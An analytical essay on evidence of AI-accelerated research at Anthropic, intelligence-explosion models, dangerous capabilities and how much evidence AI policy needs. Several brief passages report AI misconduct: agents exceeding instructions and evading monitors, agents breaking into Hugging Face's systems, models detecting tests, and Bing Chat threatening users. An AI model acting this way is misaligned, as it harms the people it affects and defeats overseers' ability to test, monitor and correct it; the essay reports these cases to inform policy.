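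Anthropic's estimates of the actual speed-up in research kept rising during the year. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the company's report on its tests of the model) gave an estimate of at least 1.5. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7.

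The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. The main measurement was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution.

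METR itself pointed out many of the weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the acceleration falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look fast. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the change. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power used to train a model) was not the cause, but other inputs, such as staff and experiments, remain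 possible causes.

Readers can't resolve this themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI helps.

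Employees' impressions are much weaker evidence than the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence, with good reason. Its *June–August 2025 progress report* describes an early-2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools made them faster. Those tools are long out of date, but people may be no better now at judging their own speed.

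AI may also have been doing the easy parts of the research first. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) note that several prominent researchers think agents that improve algorithms have reached only the low-hanging fruit. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster through 82 improvements. People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1%. The AI agents could spend up to $10,000 each and made only small contributions. The test used models from the first half of 2026, so newer ones might do better, but it suggests that AI can do much of the routine research and still make little progress on the harder parts. It also fits METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant.

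### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

A research team that works twice as fast because of AI is still far from an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement in AI would speed up research enough to produce the next one sooner, without a constantly growing number of people or computers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this self-sustaining acceleration and try to work out how close it is.

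The model has two feedback loops. First, each improvement in algorithms usually makes the next one harder to find, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of new discoveries by more than 1% through the two loops combined, progress accelerates by itself. If the rate rises by less than 1%, progress fades unless somebody adds people or compute.

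Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself, and that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Research productivity would therefore have to at least double each time the horizon doubles (1.15^5 is about 2.0), but it has risen by about half per doubling (1.09^5 is about 1.5).

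The 9% depends on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, a kind of evidence METR distrusts. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. In a METR (2026) note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They add that AI might rapidly get better at optimising AI benchmarks without improving much at other valuable work, so the acceleration would affect society less.

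The GovAI paper considers a later stage, when AI does all AI research. The answer then depends mainly on the returns to research effort, called *r*. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* defines *r* so that if research effort grows by *g*% a year, software quality grows by *r* × *g*%. Equivalently, each doubling of the total research effort so far doubles software quality *r* times.

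Under full automation, the AI systems are the researchers, so doubling software quality also doubles the research workforce. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes the same time. The table uses the GovAI paper's lowest and highest central estimates of *r*, 1.2 and 1.9, and a less favourable value. It also uses the paper's assumption that the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

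| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Improvement in software needed before progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 9 months | Never happens |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.8 months | About 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1.2 months | About 130-fold |

If *r* is 1.2, progress takes about three years to become ten times as fast, and *r* would have to hold steady while software improved a millionfold. If *r* is 1.9, the same speedup takes around 15 months and requires software to improve only about 130-fold. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues mention that algorithmic progress has cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, about 700-fold in seven years.

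The paper uses a slightly different formula, in which *r* equals λ/β. Here λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last, which matches the simpler formula only if λ is 1. The paper uses averages from three fields of AI research, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which give a factor of 0.76. Progress would then become ten times as fast in about 17 months, and advances that take a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

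A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes research about 2.6 times as fast, but the paper notes that extra researchers tend to duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, the 17 months would become about 23. The starting pace is also debatable. A 700-fold gain in seven years is one doubling every nine months, not every 4.5, and starting from that pace would roughly double all of these times. The 700-fold figure is probably too low, though, because it leaves out gains from later stages of training. On the other hand, the calculation doesn't include any sudden jump when millions of automated researchers first start work.

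None of this matters much if *r* is below 1, which it might be. The estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), and their 90% intervals for the three fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which progress fades. Ho and Whitfill say that work on the question so far has used flawed data and models. They had to approximate research effort by the number of people publishing papers, and their data come from years when compute was growing fast. If some of the gains credited to software came from bigger computers, the true *r* is lower. The estimates also omit most improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*.

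Even a high *r* wouldn't be enough if something else held research back:

- **Compute.** Researchers test ideas by running experiments. If useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Nobody knows yet whether they must.
- **Time.** A large training run can take three months or more. At an *r* of 1.9 the fifth doubling takes 1.2 months, so developers would have to improve models without retraining them from scratch.
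- **Data.** Text from the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028. In coding and mathematics, models can learn from checking their own attempts, but biology still needs slow experiments.
- **Tasks that AI can't do.** If people must still choose the research directions, they set the pace, however fast the rest becomes. METR's finding that models can't design useful evaluations is relevant here.

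METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR's understanding of possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment and that METR isn't confident in the conclusion. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a study based on the same kind of model, also warns against putting much faith in its specific numbers. The calculations are most useful for identifying what to measure. They make an explosion plausible, but I would not estimate its likelihood more precisely than that, and neither would most of the people who built the models.

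### How dangerous the models are

Fast progress at checkable tasks does not by itself show that AI is dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

The most worrying test results are in hacking. UK AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. One of them, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

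The range was easier than many real networks. It had no active defenders or working defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. The Hugging Face break-in offers partial evidence, since OpenAI's agents got into a real company's systems and the company then caught them. Frontier models already seem able to do serious damage to weakly defended networks, but how they would fare against a bank or a military network is much less certain.

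The evidence on biological weapons is weaker, and some of it is reassuring. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices between June and August 2025. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. All of them attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. On the trial's main measure, about 5.2% of the AI group completed the core of the process, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

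Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate; by a rough calculation, the chance of missing it was about 70%. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a modest benefit. It also provides little information about 2026 models or about trained biologists, who could use advice a beginner couldn't follow. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models.

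Loss of control is even harder to test, because a model in an experiment can usually do little harm and may behave differently outside it. In real incidents, agents have sometimes exceeded their instructions and evaded their monitors, but these incidents don't establish the most serious warning, that people would be unable to stop such agents.

### Whether slow adoption protects society

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that even rapid technical progress would leave institutions time to adapt. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners had electricity for about 40 years before they got its full benefit, because they first had to redesign their buildings and production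 lines around it.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis. When outsiders checked it, they found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Experience like that makes hospitals and regulators cautious, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They compare its importance to that of electricity and the internet, and they want governments to build resilience against accidents and misuse instead of trying to keep powerful models out of people's hands.

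Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that professionals had started using chatbots within a few years, often before their employers had a policy on it. They also argued that AI capable enough to do the work of adapting would remove many of the delays that slowed the adoption of electricity.

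Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is much stronger for jobs and the economy than for cyberattacks or automated AI research. Slow adoption limits how quickly hospitals and banks come to depend on AI, but hackers and AI companies can use a new model without anyone's permission. The research speed-up at Anthropic came largely from models it had not released, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test inside OpenAI.

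The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor and several of their opponents agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could match people at nearly everything, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They differ mainly on how likely such an explosion is. In November 2026, Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models did badly on them, according to Newsroom America.

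### The record of forecasts and alarms

Some earlier warnings about AI were premature. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that was weak by current standards but wrote fairly coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Geoffrey Hinton, who now says Congress has about a year to act, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need radiologists.

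Sceptics have a poor record too. Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning, the method behind today's models, was "hitting a wall"; ChatGPT appeared eight months later. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave it 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that even METR's staff did not expect the acceleration they found at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

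Past errors suggest that forecasters have tended to underestimate how well models would do on tests and to overestimate how soon AI would change the world. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. Zvi thinks that METR's findings put research acceleration several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real-world tasks that models can do by more than a hundredfold. Both can be right, because one is measuring the speed of AI research and the other is measuring performance on real-world tasks.

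Surveys of experts are a weak guide because small changes in wording produce very different answers. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047, 13 years sooner than in a survey the year before. The date was 2116 for what ought to be nearly the same question, when machines could fully automate every occupation.

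Anyone can check forecasts that extrapolate from time horizons. GovAI cites tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. If the time horizon starts at 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches about 1,700 hours by June 2028, which is roughly ten months of full-time work. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches about 230 hours, or six weeks. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that the fast growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already using much of their compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and could no longer increase that amount so quickly. METR's November results don't show such a slowdown on checkable tasks, but the forecast covers another year.

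## How much evidence an urgent measure needs

A government can't decide when to act from a survey whose answer shifts by almost 70 years with the wording of the question, and clearer evidence may come only once the harm has occurred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change within months, but evidence about their effects on society takes much longer to gather. A government that acts early may impose useless rules that are hard to remove, but if it waits for conclusive data, it may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't assess which mistake is worse.

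David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. City planners in 1910 could have laid out streets differently if they had foreseen traffic jams, but doing so in 1970 would have meant demolishing much of the city.

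Collingridge's dilemma also holds that a technology becomes harder to control over time, and this applies to AI. A developer can't recall an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) after releasing it. Bengio and colleagues also point out that a few models now underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so repairing a fault after release can disrupt many services at once. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that would be easy to correct.

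### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against mass-casualty disasters. He said that AI rules should rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that regulators should first understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing computer systems already make possible. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to behave like a normal technology, think estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them.

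*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring strong evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from being gathered. Companies know the most about their models and have little reason to publish bad news about them. If lawmakers won't require disclosure until someone proves harm, outsiders can't get the data they would need to prove it, and lawmakers can then cite the lack of proof as a reason to delay further.

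Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 process measures, including registration of models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had only one of these fully in place in February 2025, a government AI institute.

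They also see a historical pattern of industries asking for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", a year after the Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The industry was wrong about tobacco and fossil fuels, but other alarms have turned out to be mistaken. In 1977 American regulators proposed to ban saccharin, a sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban, required a warning label and called for more research. Scientists later found that the effect in rats did not carry over to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. The saccharin case supports the distinction that Casper and colleagues draw, since Congress chose a process rule while it waited for evidence and avoided a pointless ban.

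One of Casper and colleagues' main targets was a 2024 online article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, which argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found its proposals too vague to act on and complained that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to industry. The version that Bommasani and 19 co-authors published in *Science* in July 2025 reads much less like a case for delay. It argues that policy should draw on evidence and also speed up its production. It supports more disclosure of companies' safety practices, legal protection for outside researchers, and monitoring for harm after release.

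Newsom had meanwhile asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, who all co-wrote the *Science* article, to lead a study of frontier AI policy. Their report, published in June 2025, counted simulations, adversarial tests and lessons from other industries as evidence, along with observed harm. As an example, they noted that people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. The report recommended transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and California adopted several of these ideas in SB 53 three months later.

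The two camps agree about process rules more than their rhetoric suggests. They differ over how much proof a government needs before it imposes binding limits. On that question, Casper and colleagues say only that such rules need careful cost-benefit analysis. Casper and colleagues are also too quick to call the downside of registration "practically negligible". If an agency has nobody who can interpret companies' filings, the filings take up safety staff's time and may give the public false confidence.

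*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that the field's largest conference help settle what the evidence shows. But Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023. A consensus formed there would therefore not be independent of the companies the policy would affect.

### The precautionary principle

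In environmental law, the precautionary principle addresses how to act under uncertainty. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions of the principle require whoever wants to introduce a new technology to prove that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including regulation. For example, banning a pesticide might let malaria spread, so the ban would also need proof of safety. Nassim Taleb and colleagues (2014) tried to defend the principle by limiting it to risks of ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone.

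A principle that tells governments to avoid ruin is of limited help with AI, because both sides can describe a ruinous outcome. Campaigners for a ban fear that people will lose control of superintelligence. Amodei fears that an authoritarian state will build powerful AI first if democracies stop. Governments can't use the principle to choose between these fears without estimating how likely each outcome is and how much a given policy would change that likelihood. The Rio wording also requires a comparison, because judging whether a measure is cost-effective means weighing its cost against its benefit.

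### A simple threshold

The comparison needs four quantities. Let *p* be the probability of the harm if the government does nothing, *H* the size of the harm, *s* the share of it that a measure would avert, and *C* the cost of the measure. The expected benefit is *p* × *H* × *s*, so the measure is worth its cost if

*p* > *C* / (*H* × *s*)

The figures below are invented and serve only to show how the threshold moves.

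| Measure | Cost | Harm | Share of harm averted | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | $50 million | $1 trillion | 2% | 0.25% |
| Testing regime | $2 billion | $1 trillion | 20% | 1% |
| Pause | $300 billion | $20 trillion | 30% | 5% |

The reporting duty prevents very little of the harm, but it needs the least evidence because it costs so little. Someone who puts the danger at 1 in 200 should support it and oppose the other two measures.

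The pause meets its threshold only because the table pairs it with a much larger harm. If the harm were $1 trillion, the pause would avert $300 billion, exactly what it costs, so it would be worthwhile only if the harm were certain. People may therefore disagree about a pause because they disagree about how bad a disaster would be, even if they agree on how likely it is.

The share of the harm that a measure averts matters as much, though people discuss it less. If officials never read the reports and the reporting duty averts 0.1% of the harm instead of 2%, its threshold rises from 0.25% to 5%, the same as for the pause.

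A measure can also pass its threshold and still be the wrong choice. Suppose the testing regime would also avert 20% of the $20 trillion harm, and the government must choose between testing and a pause. Compared with testing, the pause averts another 10% of the harm, worth $2 trillion, and costs $298 billion more. It beats testing only if the probability exceeds about 15%, three times the threshold in the table.

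### What the threshold leaves out

The formula treats the decision as now or never, but a government can often wait and learn more. If waiting would reveal for certain whether the danger is real, the government would adopt the measure only if it were needed, which would save (1 − *p*) × *C* on average. But delay would also lose some fraction of the expected benefit, which is *p* × *H* × *s*.

At a probability of 6%, the pause has an expected benefit of $360 billion and waiting saves $282 billion, so waiting is better unless the delay would destroy more than 78% of the benefit. For the reporting duty, waiting saves only $47 million and puts $1.2 billion at risk, so it is a mistake if the delay would destroy more than 4% of the benefit. Real information is never this clear, which weakens the case for waiting in both examples, but waiting is still easier to justify for expensive measures than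 for cheap ones.

Policymakers also learn little by waiting unless somebody is collecting the information. The reporting duty is therefore more valuable than its 2% suggests, since the reports could prevent a mistaken $300 billion pause or show that a pause is necessary. Delay has so far been the default in the United States, where AI legislation has "largely stalled", according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

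A government can repeal a reporting duty within a year or so, but it can't recall a downloaded model or bring back researchers who moved abroad during a pause. When one of two possible mistakes is permanent, it makes sense to require less evidence for measures that prevent it. However, laws are harder to repeal than they look, because agencies and compliance firms come to depend on them.

**False alarms.** Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 9 of those 10 but also flags 5% of the safe ones. It would flag about 50 safe models along with the 9 dangerous ones, so roughly five of every six alarms would be false. If holding back harmless models cost $4 billion, the total cost of the testing regime in the table would rise from $2 billion to $6 billion, and its threshold would rise from 1% to 3%.

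An urgent measure can itself cause harm. A pause in one country, for example, might give the lead to a less careful developer elsewhere. If the pause raised the chance of a separate $20 trillion disaster by one percentage point, it would add $200 billion to the expected cost, and the threshold would rise from 5% to 8.3%. Delayed medical advances would also add to the expected cost.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is no record of past AI catastrophes to calibrate a forecast, but deciding on a measure requires only judging whether the probability is above or below the threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a chance of about 2% that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. Spread evenly over the period, 2% is roughly 0.03% a year. If the reporting duty cost $50 million a year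 and the harm were $20 trillion, the threshold would be 0.0125%, so even the superforecasters' figure would justify the duty, though it would fall far short of justifying the pause.

The lack of disasters so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch. At the usual 95% confidence level, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. It would take about 300 model releases without a disaster to show that the risk per release was below 1%, assuming the new models are no more dangerous than the old ones.

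The formula is least useful for human extinction, because if *H* is large enough, almost any probability justifies almost any cost. Someone could use the same arithmetic to defend either a global ban on advanced AI or a race to build it before a hostile state does. The best protection against this is to ask what evidence there is for *s*, since a tiny chance of an enormous disaster is a reason to spend money only if the spending would make the disaster less likely.

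### Triggers and sunset clauses

A trigger is an observation, specified in advance, that brings a stated measure into force. For example, if two independent laboratories find that a model can guide untrained volunteers through making a dangerous virus, a law might require the developer to withhold the model until its safeguards pass a new test. Legislators writing such a rule have to decide what to measure, who measures it, which result triggers the restriction, what the restriction is and who may lift it.

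Triggers let people act together without agreeing on forecasts, because a sceptic who thinks the triggering observation will never come loses little by accepting the rule. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about automated AI research, where much of the disagreement is over how far automation can go. A trigger can also save the months that a government would otherwise spend debating its response.

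Companies already have voluntary triggers, which Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments. In the version of Meta's policy that they describe, Meta would withhold a model it judged "high" risk and stop developing one it judged "critical" risk. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies acted without showing that the models were dangerous, which would have required much more evidence.

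One weakness of these commitments is that a company can rewrite its own policy. The policies also rarely give a number for acceptable risk, whereas aircraft designers must show that a catastrophic failure would happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. And some models can tell when they are being tested, so the tests may fail to flag a dangerous one. Amodei's latest proposal for legislation includes a binding trigger. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the government could block training or use of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match.

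A trigger based on a real incident is harder to miss but comes later. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, advises people who want a slowdown to draft good laws now for use in the days after a "warning shot". He thinks politicians could then be 10 or 100 times as willing to act as they are today, but that many of the legislators would know little about AI and the public might want to punish the companies. That is a good reason to draft laws early, and an even better reason to enact the trigger beforehand, because a trigger written into law limits the response as well as starting it.

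A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Supporters must then show that the rule still works, instead of opponents having to assemble a majority to repeal it. A sunset is most useful for rules that may become outdated. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every seven months, it would grow about 11-fold during a two-year sunset. If it doubles every four months, it would grow 64-fold. Congress would be reviewing the rule in very different circumstances in either case.

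Sunsets can let measures last too long or end too soon, though. Congress set some surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in 2005 but repeatedly extended them, and the last lapsed only in 2020. The federal ban on assault weapons expired on schedule in 2004, mainly because its supporters lacked the votes to renew it. A sunset suits a pause or a numerical limit much better than a testing agency, which would struggle to hire good scientists if it might close in two years.

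### Low-regret measures

A low-regret measure is worth taking even if the warning that prompted it proves wrong. In an August 2026 report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Fist and colleagues look for such measures in response to the employee letter on pacing. They divide the letter's argument into three claims and find that some are better supported than others.

The first claim is that frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research. Fist and colleagues find some empirical support for rapid progress in that direction, but much less evidence about how far automation would speed up AI development. METR's later assessment of Anthropic, from October, adds some support for a speed-up. The second claim, that automation would pose serious risks, rests mostly on qualitative arguments that Fist and colleagues can't rule out. They think the third claim, that an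 option to pace AI is a good response, depends entirely on how governments implement it. In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

They nevertheless want the government to prepare, partly because of the danger itself and partly because they fear a backlash. If AI causes serious disruption and no plan exists, politicians may adopt a crude measure, such as a broad ban on new data centers. This argument should appeal even to people who dislike regulation. But a ready-made plan also makes intervention more likely, including by officials who misjudge the danger.

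Each measure has to pass five tests. It should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers never arrive
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few firms

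They judge that twenty-three recommendations pass. One is to give CAISI, the government's testing center, at least $84 million a year, which would pay for 184 staff. The government will need people who understand frontier models whether the danger is cyberattacks, loss of control or merely a lot of bad software. Another is for CAISI to write guidelines for a sudden acceleration in AI, including thresholds and if-then commitments. No one would be bound to follow the guidelines, and writing them would mainly take staff time.

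Their strongest example has little to do with AI. They want the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year on genetic sequencing of samples from travellers, clinics and wastewater, to catch new pathogens early. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Assuming, for illustration, that the chance of another pandemic on that scale is only 1% a year, the programme would pay for itself if it prevented one part in 2,000 of the expected damage, even if no AI system ever helped anyone make a virus.

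Other items on the list fit the label less well. Fist and colleagues want tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as well as joint US-Chinese guidelines on AI risk. The controls cost American firms sales and could make China less willing to cooperate. The controls may still be good policy, but someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated would have good reason to regret them. The third of the five tests is therefore worth applying to each recommendation separately.

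### Anthropic's move from transparency to binding rules

Amodei says his company changed its position in response to evidence. To explain why Anthropic at first asked only for transparency, he cites the Collingridge dilemma and a point he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. Evidence from transparency laws could later support narrower, stricter rules "when and if risks become more definite".

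In June 2026 Amodei said that the risks were "clearly here". His main example was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. He called for a system based on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed safety tests.

This condition was too vague to serve as a trigger. It specifies no measurement or result that would satisfy it, and it leaves Anthropic to judge when it has been met. Amodei also stated it in the same essay in which he announced that events had met it. The closest Anthropic came to an earlier public commitment was an October 2024 post urging governments to act within 18 months, a deadline that doesn't depend on the evidence. A usable trigger would have been, for example, a promise to support mandatory testing once a model could take over a simulated corporate network without help. Mythos Preview did that in UK AISI's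 tests in April 2026, so the evidence behind Amodei's change of mind was substantial, even though he hadn't specified it beforehand.

By his own account, only hacking had clearly met the condition by June. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting autonomously might come soon after. A strict reading would support binding rules on cyber risks first and on the others later. In practice, though, a law can take a year or two to come into force, so if legislators start writing it only after the evidence is complete, it will probably arrive late.

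This vagueness would let another company look at the same test results and say that the risks were not yet definite, and nobody could show that it was wrong. Amodei's November essay contains a second vague condition. He writes that he believes people can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he does not say what finding would change Anthropic's mind.

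### When the companies hold the evidence

Every threshold and trigger depends on facts that developers know best. Bengio and colleagues write that outsiders usually can't see the data that went into a model, the safety problems that arose during development, or the results of internal tests. Companies also use models internally that are more capable than any the public can examine. Outside scientists can't repeat the work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

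Companies don't always record or publish evidence of danger. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers against putting dangers in writing, since a plaintiff's lawyer may later obtain the email. A company that follows this advice has no written record to disclose. They also cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem, but according to Casper and colleagues it never published a report explaining what had gone wrong.

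If companies publish reassuring test results more often than alarming ones, a model with no published result is more likely than average to be dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, and that companies publish 80% of reassuring results but only 10% of alarming ones. Among 100 models, 18 of the 90 safe ones and 9 of the 10 dangerous ones would have no published result. A model without one would then have a one in three chance of being dangerous, up from one in ten. Companies do have legitimate reasons to withhold results, such as protecting trade secrets and not helping attackers, and the more often they withhold good news too, the weaker this evidence becomes. A lawmaker would still be wrong to treat the absence of published harm as evidence of safety.

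One remedy is to put the burden of proof on whoever can produce the evidence most cheaply, as drug regulators do when they require manufacturers to run trials. This works only if the required proof can be produced. Nobody can currently prove that a frontier model is safe in every use, so a rule requiring such proof would amount to a ban.

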